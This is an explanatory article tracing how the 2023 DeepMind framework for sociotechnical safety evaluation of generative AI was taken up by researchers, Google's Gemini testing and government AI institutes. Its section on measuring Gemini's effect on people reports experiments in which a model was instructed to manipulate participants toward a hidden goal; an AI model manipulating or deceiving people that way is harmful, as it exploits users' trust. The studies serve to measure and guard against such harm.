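# Reception and influence of the sociotechnical AI evaluation framework co-authored by Ben Bariach

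## What the 2023 paper proposed

A safety evaluation measures the harm an AI system has done or might do. In 2023, most evaluations of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, tested the model by itself by giving it prompts and scoring its output. In October of that year, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Marchal et al., 2023), by thirteen researchers at Google DeepMind, argued that such tests cannot show a system to be safe. It proposed a three-layer framework in which evaluators also study the people who use a system and the society around them. The approach is "sociotechnical" because it treats a technology and the people and institutions around it as one system.

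The thirteen authors, in alphabetical order, are Ben Bariach, Stevie Bergman, Iason Gabriel, Conor Griffin, Lisa Anne Hendricks, William Isaac, Jackie Kay, Arianna Manzini, Nahema Marchal, Juan Mateos-Garcia, Maribeth Rauh, Verena Rieser and Laura Weidinger. Credit for the framework goes to the whole group because the paper has no section on who did what, and its order of names is a poor guide. Bariach is tenth in the paper, eleventh in DeepMind's announcement of it, and ninth on DeepMind's publications page, which omits Kay. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile of him mentions AI safety work at Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI but gives no job title for 2023.

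### The argument from system safety

The argument for evaluating more than the model itself comes from engineering. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, observed that many modern accidents happen without any part breaking. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) gives the example of a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had instructions to make the computer respond to any fault in the plant by sounding an alarm and leaving every control where it was. A sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low flow, so the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air. Every component had worked as specified, so more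 reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

Leveson used such cases to distinguish reliability from safety. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability, meaning how likely it is to meet its specification, by taking it out of the plant and testing it. But the valve's safety depends on what it is connected to, and a valve that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another. Leveson calls safety an emergent property because it arises from the way the parts interact.

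In Leveson's analysis, the parts of a system include people. In 1995 an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot trying to select a radio beacon called Rozo typed "R" into the flight computer, which interpreted it as a different beacon. Leveson lists seven explanations for the error, each sufficient by itself. They include the crew's haste, the airline's training, a mismatch between the charts and the computer, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Most of them lie outside the flight computer. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2016), which the DeepMind paper cites, applies the same kind of analysis to the recall of the drug Vioxx and the contamination of a Canadian town's water supply. Leveson had thus extended the approach from chemical plants to social systems before DeepMind did.

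"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems", a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, starts from the premise that context determines whether a capability causes harm. It gives two reasons why testing the model alone is insufficient. First, people suffer harm outside the test, so a test score is only a proxy for it. Second, some risks arise only when the model, its users and the wider setting interact, as when someone reads a false output and believes it.

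Bariach and his co-authors used rather less of Leveson's method. Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control, and looks for the constraint that should have prevented it and why it did not hold. The 2023 framework sorts evaluations by how much of an AI system's surroundings they cover. The analogy with engineering is also a little loose, because an engineer usually knows which plant a valve is for, while a general-purpose chatbot is not built for a single setting, a difficulty they acknowledge.

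### The three layers

Capability evaluation tests a model or its components in isolation. The components include the training data as well as the outputs. The authors list three methods:

- human annotation, in which people judge outputs against set criteria;
- benchmarking, in which the model works through a fixed set of tasks with known intended results;
- adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output.

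Benchmarks are comparatively quick and cheap to repeat, so developers can run them throughout training.

Human interaction evaluation examines what happens to people when they use an AI system. It needs human participants. Some social scientists had proposed using simulated participants instead, but the authors considered that approach too immature to rely on. A behavioural experiment can isolate one factor under controlled conditions, such as whether a humanlike manner makes people trust a system too much. User research examines a particular application, in a laboratory or in a real workplace such as a hospital. Passive monitoring tracks how people use a system after release, which is more realistic but rarely isolates a cause. This layer also covers the workers who label harmful outputs and may suffer from seeing them.

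Systemic impact evaluation studies an AI system's effects on society, the economy or the environment. Some effects are too slight to detect in a single conversation, or appear only when many people use the same system, such as creative work becoming more alike. The methods are staged releases and pilot studies, impact assessments before or after deployment, and forecasts and simulations. For example, an economist can compare a model's expected capabilities with the tasks that make up a job.

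The paper does not rank the layers or put them in sequence. Evaluators can work on all three at once, and some systemic evaluation can start before a model exists, by studying the effects of a comparable older technology. In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, DeepMind's announcement of the paper, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) describe the distinction between layers as a matter of degree. The paper describes capability testing as a core but insufficient part of safety evaluation.

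Evaluators must first decide which harms to look for. To help with this, the authors merged earlier lists of possible harms into one taxonomy with six areas: representation and toxicity, misinformation, information and safety (leaks of private or dangerous information), malicious use, human autonomy and integrity, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. The taxonomy covers both stereotyped images and help with biological weapons because the authors hoped that researchers on present-day harms and researchers on extreme risks, who had mostly worked apart, could share one framework.

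Operationalisation means turning a broad concept such as "misinformation" into something evaluators can measure, and the paper recommends doing this separately at each layer. For dangerous information, a capability test might check whether the model can produce harmful biological instructions. A human interaction study might estimate how likely a laboratory worker is to follow such instructions by accident, or how much difficulty a malicious user would have. A systemic study might model how the resulting substance could spread. Poor operationalisation makes an evaluation invalid, and the paper gives the example of a published test of stereotyping that included the harmless word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon".

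### The misinformation case

The paper's most detailed example is misinformation. At the capability layer, evaluators can check a model's answers against reference works. But accuracy is a weak guide to deception, since a fake video of a cat scuba diving is false but fools hardly anyone. The paper therefore also proposes measuring how credible an output is and how much it bears on public affairs. At the human interaction layer, evaluators would measure whether people are deceived or change their minds. At the systemic layer, they would measure trust in the media across a population, or the amount of false synthetic material in circulation.

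Some invented numbers show why the layers can disagree. Suppose two systems answer the same questions.

| Invented figures | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are false | 4% | 2% |
| False answers that users believe | 25% | 80% |
| All answers that mislead a user | 1% | 1.6% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. A capability test measures only the first row, so it ranks System B higher for making half as many errors. This order is wrong, because System B misleads its users 60% more often. At these error rates, the test gets the order wrong whenever users are more than twice as likely to believe System B's errors as System A's.

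Users may well believe some systems more often than others. The paper cites research in which people more often believed systems that mimicked their own way of speaking, and more readily believed synthetic misinformation in video than in text. As a proposal and a survey, the paper did not measure how much belief differs between two real chatbots. If users believed both equally often, the capability ranking would stand.

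A belief rate measured with students in a laboratory may not hold for patients at home. This is a problem of external validity, which is how far a test result holds outside the conditions of the test. Scale can also reverse the ranking again. If System A answers ten million questions a day and System B one million (also invented figures), A misleads people 100,000 times a day and B 16,000 times.

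### The survey of existing evaluations

To find out how much testing of each kind existed, the authors and their reviewers collected every relevant evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included only actual evaluations, such as a dataset with a metric or a user study, that someone had already applied to a generative AI system. They then sorted the entries by layer, area of harm and type of output.

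Weidinger and Isaac report that, by layer, 85.6% of the evaluations tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. They call this shortage of evaluations beyond the model the context gap. They also found gaps in the modalities and harms covered. Three quarters of the evaluations dealt with text, only four covered audio, and none covered video. Coverage of harms was thin, especially for information and safety, human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Even in better-studied areas, coverage was narrow, with 60 of 83 evaluations of representation harms covering only text. Those on discriminatory bias tended to test for binary gender or skin colour and leave out age, religion, disability and class.

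These figures date from 2023 (an update followed in 2024) and cover only the evaluations that one group of researchers knew about. The researchers do not claim that their list is complete. They also counted only tests that had already been applied to generative AI, which excluded existing tests for hateful video that nobody had yet tried on such a system. The 9.1% may understate the work on human interaction because companies test products on users all the time but, as the researchers note, seldom publish the results. Still, unpublished tests give outsiders no evidence about safety, and a few missed papers could not close the gap between 85.6% and 5.3%.

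### Who should evaluate what

The authors divide evaluation work by who is best placed to do it. Developers know their own models and have the main responsibility for capability evaluation. Companies that build applications on those models can see how customers behave, so human interaction evaluation falls mainly to them, though Weidinger and Isaac also give public authorities a part in it. Systemic impact evaluation goes mainly to governments, civic groups and other third parties, which have expertise in fields such as public health. Governments also have a duty to protect the public over the long term. One company often both develops the model and sells the application, which makes it responsible for both capability and human interaction evaluation.

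This division of responsibility is weakest at the systemic layer, where governments have the main responsibility but may depend on companies for part of the evidence. The paper notes that application makers hold private data on how people use their products, which puts them in a key position to study systemic impact.

Another problem with developers' own tests is that a team running the same benchmark every week will start to improve the model's score on it, whether or not the model becomes safer. "Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" explains this with Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The paper therefore separates the tests that guide development from assurance evaluations, which evaluators keep from the model's developers and use to inform a release decision. It calls for independent bodies to run some assurance evaluations,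 and for the results to reach decision-makers early enough to delay or stop a release.

Several governments have since set up AI safety institutes, some since renamed, which are public bodies that test advanced AI models. Under the paper's division of labour, such a body would mainly evaluate systemic impact, although the authors also saw good reasons for outsiders to run their own capability evaluations.

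## How Google DeepMind and other researchers built on the framework

The 2023 survey covered only evaluations its authors and reviewers already knew about. All thirteen authors, including Bariach, then joined three colleagues to search more systematically for *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations, combining terms for each area of harm with the names of commercial models and words such as "audit". They also read the documentation that companies publish with their models, followed citations to find missed evaluations, and invited submissions through an online form. The search covered English-language work from January 2018 to 15 December 2023, two months past the earlier survey's cut-off, and produced a public list of more than 200 evaluations.

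Rauh and colleagues sorted the list by the framework's three layers, as well as by harm and type of output. Because they designed the framework themselves, their use of it is weak evidence that anyone else would find the layers easy to apply.

They found the same three gaps as before, in the types of output tested, the harms covered and the context considered, with malicious use now among the most neglected harms. They attribute the context gap partly to access. Companies publish many of their tests alongside a new model, when they are mainly reporting what it can do. Outsiders can usually send prompts to a commercial model but cannot inspect its training data or filters.

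Their closer look at bias tests shows that coverage can be thin even where there are many evaluations. Of 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity harms, 23% measured bias through associations between binary gender and occupation, such as whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. The finding is milder than it sounds, because only six of these evaluations tested nothing else, according to a footnote. The footnote puts the total at 21, which would be 22%.

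Winogender and Winobias, two of the best-known bias tests, began as checks on whether software could work out which person a pronoun refers to. Gender and occupation were a sensible choice for that narrow task. Because the tests were convenient, developers then reused them to measure social bias in general, although they are a poor measure of it, and OpenAI borrowed the design to test its image generator DALL-E 2.

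Rauh and colleagues suggest some quick fixes. Evaluators can transcribe speech or caption images and then apply existing text tests, but a transcript loses sarcasm, and a captioning system that tends to describe motorcyclists as men will distort a measurement of gender bias. Evaluators can also use one AI model to write test prompts for another or to grade its answers. This works best for unsafe outputs and is less useful for harms that arise in use or after wide deployment. These fixes help with the first two gaps but do little to close the context gap. For that, they recommend established methods from economics, ethnography and the study of human-computer interaction.

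### What Google DeepMind did with Gemini

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), released in April 2024, describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini, its family of general-purpose models. Nineteen people wrote the report, including four who had worked with Bariach on the 2023 paper. Bariach is not a co-author of the report.

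"Holistic" refers mainly to the range of harms. The company tested for established harms, such as risks to children, biased portrayals and privacy leaks, and for emerging ones, such as help with making biological weapons. Different research communities tend to study the two kinds of harm, but the authors found that testing for both required largely the same methods, infrastructure and institutions. This supports the hope expressed in the 2023 paper that one framework could serve both groups. Oversight stayed partly separate, with one internal council reviewing ethics and safety in general and another concentrating on extreme risks.

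The report also describes how the company put the 2023 paper's assurance evaluations into practice. These evaluations covered the most critical categories of harm and used prompts that the development team could not see, partly to keep the prompts out of the training data. Development evaluations, by contrast, regularly showed the team how successive versions performed against a safety policy. Before the first Gemini release, the general safety council met to learn how to interpret the assurance results.

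This meets part of what the 2023 paper recommended, since the results reached senior decision-makers before release. But the people who ran these assurance tests, though separate from the development team, still worked for Google. Outside groups also tested Gemini. Weidinger and colleagues give no scores from either set of tests and do not report whether a bad result ever delayed a launch.

The company was still using the same two terms a year later, when a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through development and assurance evaluations before release. Google had not yet published the model card, which would have given outsiders some of the results.

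The Gemini work covered much less than the framework's full scope. Weidinger and colleagues cite the 2023 paper repeatedly, on the shortage of tests for images and audio, the division of labour between evaluators, and the need to look beyond the model. Yet they write that the company focused on "early indicators of potential downstream harm", such as outputs that might lead to harm. Most of the methods were automatically graded benchmarks, including BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. People did take part as red-teamers, adapting their attacks as a conversation went on, but the tests measured the model's behaviour rather than theirs, so in the framework's terms this is capability evaluation.

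The authors acknowledge that tests of the model alone cannot show whether a user who receives false information will believe it or spot the error. They say the company was adding methods for studying people, and cite such experiments at several leading laboratories, but they report no result on how Gemini affected its users.

Starting with outputs can reasonably be defended. The report cites the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology. Early on, a developer can easily change a technology but does not know its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, change is hard. Output tests are available during training, when changes are still easy. The 2023 framework also assigns capability testing mainly to developers, but Google runs applications too, so it is also responsible for human interaction testing. The report mentions gradual launches,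 trusted testers and monitoring of user feedback, all of which resemble methods from the framework's outer layers, but treats them as downstream work outside its main subject.

### Measuring what Gemini does to people

By late 2025 Google DeepMind was using experiments on people in its release decisions. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks, for which the company sets thresholds that trigger extra precautions. The company wrote that its updated process assesses added real-world harm more directly and focuses less on capability in isolation.

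One of the risks is manipulation, which Google DeepMind tested with 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to win them over to a position and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read cards with arguments on the same topic. The researchers compared how far opinions moved and how willing people were to sign a petition or donate. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both moved people more than the cards did. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often, but the study found no significant difference in how much the two models changed people's minds. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below its alert threshold for manipulation.

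This is a real case of the problem that the invented Systems A and B illustrated earlier. A test that counted manipulative techniques would have ranked the new model as worse, while the test on people could not tell the two apart. (A study of this size could miss a small difference, so the result does not prove that they are equally manipulative.)

For biological weapons, the company also considered early results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, an outside group. The trial compared novices doing physical laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to novices who had only the internet. The 2023 paper had proposed much the same thing, measuring how much difficulty a malicious user would have.

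A far larger study of manipulation followed in March 2026. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first rated their view of a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

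- one group talked to a model with instructions to use manipulative techniques in pursuit of a hidden goal;
- another talked to a model with the same kind of goal but with instructions not to deceive or invent facts;
- a control group read cards.

All three groups received one-sided information. Participants then rated their view again, and the researchers offered them a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. Participants learned at the end that the funds, supplements and charities were fictitious.

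| Subject | Both AI groups compared with cards | Added effect of telling the model to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people changed their views or agreed to act | No significant difference |
| Finance | More people changed their views or staked money | More people strengthened an existing view |
| Health | No consistent advantage for the AI | More people reversed their view |

In health, the model without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view. This may be because the model's safeguards made it dull, as participants found it more repetitive and less helpful on health. The cards were also unusually persuasive on health, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other consumers.

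The researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the public policy conversations. The techniques appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. Although the instructed model used them more than three times as often, the outcome did not differ significantly. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with people changing their minds less, though that analysis is exploratory and cannot show cause.

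Results varied by country as well as by subject. Of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. A test in one country is therefore a poor guide to results in another, which is again a problem of external validity.

An important weakness of the outcome measure is that it counts every change of mind, whether manipulation or a sound argument produced it, so some participants may simply have learned something. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call it "persuasive efficacy". The study also looked at single conversations, so it only partly addresses effects on groups or on society. In the company's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes the materials as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but adds the safer statement that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily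 predict behaviour outside it. The company released the materials so that others could repeat the experiments, which matters because the tested model soon had a successor, whose model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, 2026) dates from February, a month before the study came out.

The study clearly shares people and ideas with the 2023 framework. It is a human interaction evaluation, and Weidinger is one of its twelve authors. But its reference list omits the 2023 paper and instead cites a 2024 paper on persuasive AI by Seliem El-Sayed and others, including Marchal and Manzini, who also co-authored the framework. There is no record of whether anyone designed the study with the framework's three layers in mind.

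### The case for a science of evaluation

Weidinger and Isaac meanwhile took the argument beyond Google DeepMind in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a paper by ten researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft Research, Hugging Face, the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They draw three lessons from fields with a longer record of safety testing.

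The first is that measurements must apply to real-world performance, which requires monitoring after release as well as testing before it. Clinical trials, for example, cannot reveal every side effect of a medicine. A US database of adverse events helped uncover heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the most affected group.

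The second lesson is that evaluators must keep refining what they measure. Car safety first focused on drivers' mistakes and later also considered how well a car protects its occupants. European rules then extended it to pedestrians and cyclists.

Third, testing requires institutions and money. The paper credits the US road safety agency with enforcing standards and securing the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s. To illustrate the cost of testing AI, it cites HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford. Running HELM once on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones, and it tested only the models' capabilities.

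The 2025 paper repeats the framework's misinformation example and adds a feedback loop. If monitoring shows that programmers often misunderstand AI-written code that works, for example, evaluators can add a legibility test to the benchmarks that developers run early on. Model tests that need few resources could gradually become better proxies for harm in use, which would ease the main practical difficulty with the outer layers.

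The manipulation study suggests that is still far off. Akbulut and colleagues had hoped that counting manipulative techniques might serve as such a proxy before release, but they found no clear relationship between the count and the effect on people. The comparison with cars and medicines also has limits, as Weidinger and colleagues concede, because developers build generative AI for open-ended use and the same prompt can produce different answers.

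### What outside researchers did with the layers

A citation alone shows little about whether researchers used the framework. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, includes the three layers in a catalogue of risk frameworks. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the 2023 paper, the 2024 report and the 2025 paper in its bibliography. Other researchers applied the layers, usually with some changes.

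In *Position*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that AI developers should preserve legitimate disagreement among annotators, the people who label data, as a reflection of human diversity. Developers commonly reduce several annotators' judgements to one "correct" label. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank divide research on language processing into three periods and match each to a layer of the framework: capability testing before the 1990s, then human interaction, and systemic impact since the launch of ChatGPT.

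The match is loose because the 2023 paper does not treat the layers as stages. Xu and colleagues also place research on bias and interpretability under human interaction, whereas a bias benchmark with no human participants would count as a capability test in the original framework. Their paper is conceptual and contains no new measurements, and they use the layers more as a vocabulary than as a method.

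Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, came closer to testing the framework's premise about context. They cite the three layers, then examine how GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and money modelled on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, covering factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Another AI model scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with it.

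For highly vulnerable users, the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge could see the profile. For users with low vulnerability, the score held steady or rose slightly. The researchers then put up to five facts about the user into the question itself, as a real person might. This raised the score for the most vulnerable users to almost 4 but left a gap of about a point. Choosing the facts that professionals thought most relevant, rather than those that users said they were most likely to share, made no significant difference.

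Because no user took part, the study is still capability evaluation by the framework's definitions, with some context added to the scoring. The researchers did not check the AI judge against human experts. A judge that has read about someone's debts and illnesses might mark down almost any answer, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The results are stronger evidence that evaluators' assumptions about the user affect the scores than that these three models endanger vulnerable people.

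The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) builds on the outermost layer, systemic impact. It cites the 2023 paper's finding about missing evaluations and aims to narrow the gap by assessing how vulnerable or resilient a society is to risks from advanced AI, rather than measuring AI's effects on that society. The two approaches are complementary because the same AI system could be tolerable in one country and dangerous in another, just as the safety of Leveson's valve depends on the plant it is in.

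### Has the context gap narrowed?

The best count of evaluations by layer still ends in December 2023. Weidinger and colleagues, citing the systematic survey, report that fewer than 6% of evaluations at that point dealt with human interaction and fewer than 10% with broader context. The earlier 2023 survey had the two shares roughly the other way round, at 9.1% for human interaction and 5.3% for systemic impact. The systematic survey's larger search may have changed the mix, or someone may have swapped the two figures. On either set of figures, at least 84% of evaluations covered only the model.

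No later count of evaluations by layer seems to have appeared. Work on human interaction has certainly increased. Akbulut and colleagues review several large experiments from 2025 in which other research groups measured how much chatbots changed people's political views. But the context gap is a proportion, and new benchmarks come out constantly, so human studies could be growing in number and still be a shrinking share of all evaluations.

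In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, the most similar recent survey, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. They scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. They deliberately left out evaluations of effects on people and society, so their results cannot show whether the gap has closed.

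On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Some of that difference probably comes from the method, because the researchers found third-party papers by searching for the subjects being scored, while a developer's report scored zero for any subject it omitted. The method less easily explains the decline in developers' average score for environmental reporting, which fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, although the first figure covers only four models.

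An employee of one developer told the researchers that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies preferred to report nothing. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the labour of labelling data and moderating content. Outside economists and environmental scientists cannot easily reconstruct such figures because, as Reuel and colleagues point out, the figures depend on what companies disclose about computing power, energy and staff.

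## Whether government AI institutes should test more than capabilities

Governments can compel companies to disclose information that outside researchers can only request. The 2023 paper gives governments the main responsibility for evaluating systemic impacts and assigns capability evaluation mainly to developers. But when the UK and the US set up AI safety institutes in November 2023, a month after the paper came out, both concentrated on capability evaluation. Within months, critics were asking the institutes to test more than capabilities.

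### What the UK and US institutes cover

In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) defined an evaluation as an assessment of a system's capabilities. It chose four areas to test before release: misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), autonomous systems, the strength of safeguards, and societal impacts.

The institute's plans went beyond its definition to include "human uplift" studies, which compare people using AI with people using existing tools such as web search. Under the framework, these count as human interaction evaluations. The societal impacts team, led by the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, was to study how AI systems affect the people who talk to them and what people use them for.

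In an early societal test, the institute asked a language model to give career advice to fictional teenagers. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent. If they were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead. The institute chose careers because biased advice could cost someone measurable earnings. No real teenagers took part, so this is still capability evaluation, but the institute wrote that it was developing studies with real users.

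The AI Security Institute published its first test results on leading models in May 2024. They covered cyber, chemical and biological risks, safeguards and autonomous systems, according to the institute's *Our fourth progress report*, but had no societal component.

The institute took its present name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025, and still works on how AI affects people. In June 2026, under the heading "Human Influence", it released RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. The institute based the benchmark on how real users put the question, in five languages and in text and speech. On its website, the institute says it tests leading systems before and after launch and has funding of £66 million a year.

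The US institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. By September 2024 it had agreements with leading developers to test their models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

### The case for wider testing

The most detailed criticism of the UK institute is *Safety first?* (2024) by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI. It spoke to dozens of people who work on AI evaluation and concluded that testing models has some value but cannot show whether the products built on them are safe in real conditions.

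Its main reason is that safety depends on more than the model. A regulator assessing a cancer drug knows roughly who will take it and can weigh the benefits against the risks. By contrast, testing GPT-4 reveals little about the safety of an app built on it, because that also depends on the app's setting and on how people behave when they use it. Leveson made the same point about valves, whose safety depends on where they are used.

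The Ada Lovelace Institute also objected that products change after testing. Even a small change can alter a product's behaviour unpredictably or override its safety features, so a government may test one version of a model while the public uses another. This objection would hold even if context did not matter, and more frequent capability tests would partly address it.

The UK institute also had limited power. It relied on voluntary agreements, and by May 2024 three of the four major developers had failed to provide the promised pre-release access to their latest models, according to press reports cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute. Where the UK institute did get access, it could usually send prompts but not inspect the training data, and it could not stop a release even if it found a serious problem.

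The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted the UK institute to work with sector regulators to test particular products. It suggested starting with AI tools the government was piloting, such as Red Box, and studying their effect on the officials who used them. It also wanted new laws giving the institute and regulators the power to block unsafe releases and access to models, training data and information on energy, water and labour. It estimated that running an established safety regime would cost more than £100 million a year, well above the UK institute's present funding.

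The Ada Lovelace Institute's longer *Under the radar?* (2024) followed two months later, drawing on interviews with 16 experts and a literature review. It makes many of the same points, but is a little hard to reconcile with the demand for a power to block releases. Of three government uses of evaluations, the Institute ranked exploring risks as the most viable at the time, followed by investigating a particular model or company, and then mandatory testing before release. The power to block releases, which the Institute most wanted, would depend on that last use. The Institute did expect effort and investment to overcome many of the tests' weaknesses, and it also wanted incident reporting and monitoring after release.

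People can support wider testing without supporting stricter regulation. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the veto of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, in October 2024. In *The United States Should Seize the Global AI Stage in California*, Omaar argued that the bill's real flaw was that systems would be judged only before release. NIST had been testing commercial facial recognition since 2000, and during the pandemic it found that some algorithms that worked well on bare faces did badly on masked ones.

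Omaar thought that language models needed more than this kind of repeat testing. A model can summarise health information accurately and still mislead, because readers differ in how they interpret and trust the summary. Omaar therefore wanted the institutes to study how models affect behaviour, trust and society, measure the models' energy use, and set up a global system for tracking AI failures. The recorded failures would show which uses deserved closer study. Unlike the Ada Lovelace Institute, Omaar was content for the institutes to have no enforcement powers and to leave decisions to regulators and policymakers.

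The US institute's leadership and staff heard similar advice at a meeting in September 2024, which the Institute for Advanced Study summarised in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024). Participants wanted the US institute to test both models and the settings in which people use them, and to employ anthropologists and other social scientists. The Ada Lovelace Institute attended, so the meeting was not an entirely independent source of this view.

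### Which policy bodies cite the framework

These arguments closely resemble the framework, but *Safety first?*, Omaar's article and the summary of the listening session do not name the 2023 paper. Omaar calls for a "sociotechnical approach", and the UK institute's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), included "developing the sociotechnical infrastructure" in the institute's mission. The word was already common in safety engineering, so its use here is not evidence of influence.

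Two organisations outside government name the paper. One is Data & Society, an American research institute, whose 2024 reading list *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* includes it among ten recommendations and credits all thirteen authors, including Bariach. The list separately includes advice from the US government's National AI Advisory Committee that the government's AI institute treat safety as "an expansive field", but it does not connect that advice to the paper.

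CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, sets out the three layers in a comment on evaluating AI. It gives the figures for human interaction and systemic impact the other way round from DeepMind's announcement. The 2025 paper on evaluation science has them in the same order as CREST, so the mistake may be in the announcement.

CREST also applies the approach to terrorism and cyber attacks, which are the main reasons given for capability testing. It draws on research into what malicious groups want, how readily they adopt new tools and how their members work together. A model that can explain how to build a weapon is more dangerous if such groups are inclined to use it, so context matters for severe risks as well.

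The US agency NIST lists the 2023 paper in the references of AI 600-1, its 2024 guide to managing the risks of generative AI, along with two earlier classifications of AI risks by Weidinger and others. The guide covers twelve kinds of risk, including environmental impacts and how people and AI systems work together. But the reference alone does not show that NIST took any of these from the paper.

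The evidence from international reports is more indirect. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define systemic risks as broader societal risks "beyond the capabilities of individual models or systems", such as effects on jobs. They warn that the European Union's AI Act gives the term nearly the opposite meaning, using it for risks specific to the most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the 2025 paper on evaluation science for Weidinger and Isaac's later argument, not for the three layers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate headings for system evaluations and "downstream impact assessment", but this too is only a resemblance to the framework. None of this shows a government institute planning its tests around the framework.

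### The case for concentrating on capabilities

In February 2024 the UK institute employed only about two dozen researchers and acknowledged that it could not test every model that companies released. Hogarth (2024), its chair, wrote in *Third progress report* that it aimed for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Every study of chatbots and public trust would have used staff who could otherwise have tested whether models help with biological weapons.

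Time was short too. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after about a year of testing, it describes three levels of effort:

- automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks with checking and reporting;
- more tailored tests with some expert input, which take one to two weeks;
- full expert red-teaming, sometimes with human uplift studies, which can take several weeks.

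Worrying results at one level lead to tests at the next. The institute considers human studies too slow and demanding to run for every risk. It uses them to learn how capable a model must be to give a malicious person real help, then uses automated tests to track whether models reach that point. The institute says it is an open question how well the automated tests predict the results of the human studies.

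The institute looked for subjects where the potential harm was greatest, government had special expertise, and others were not already doing the work. National security meets all three conditions. Testing realistically whether a model would help someone make a weapon may require sensitive information about how attackers operate, which the state holds and universities usually do not. Academics can study bias or changes in employment without a security clearance, even if companies' secrecy makes that harder.

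The AI Safety Institute never claimed to provide what its critics found missing. It wrote that its tests were not comprehensive, that it was not a regulator, and that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe". If its job is to warn ministers about a few severe dangers, a capability test does not have to establish that a product is safe for every user. But a company can still mention a government test when it launches a product, and customers may find the test more reassuring than the institute intended.

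The writer Dean Ball defended the US institute in early 2025, after a White House memo had suggested that agencies consider dismissing recent hires, who made up nearly all of the institute's staff. In *On the US AI Safety Institute*, Ball argued that assessing threats such as engineered diseases and large cyber attacks is clearly a job for government. The institute had skilled staff and agreements to test models before release, and if the administration closed it, the government would have to rebuild it. Ball also worried that a Chinese company might publish a dangerous model that anyone could copy. Monitoring after release would then come too late, because nobody can recall the copies.

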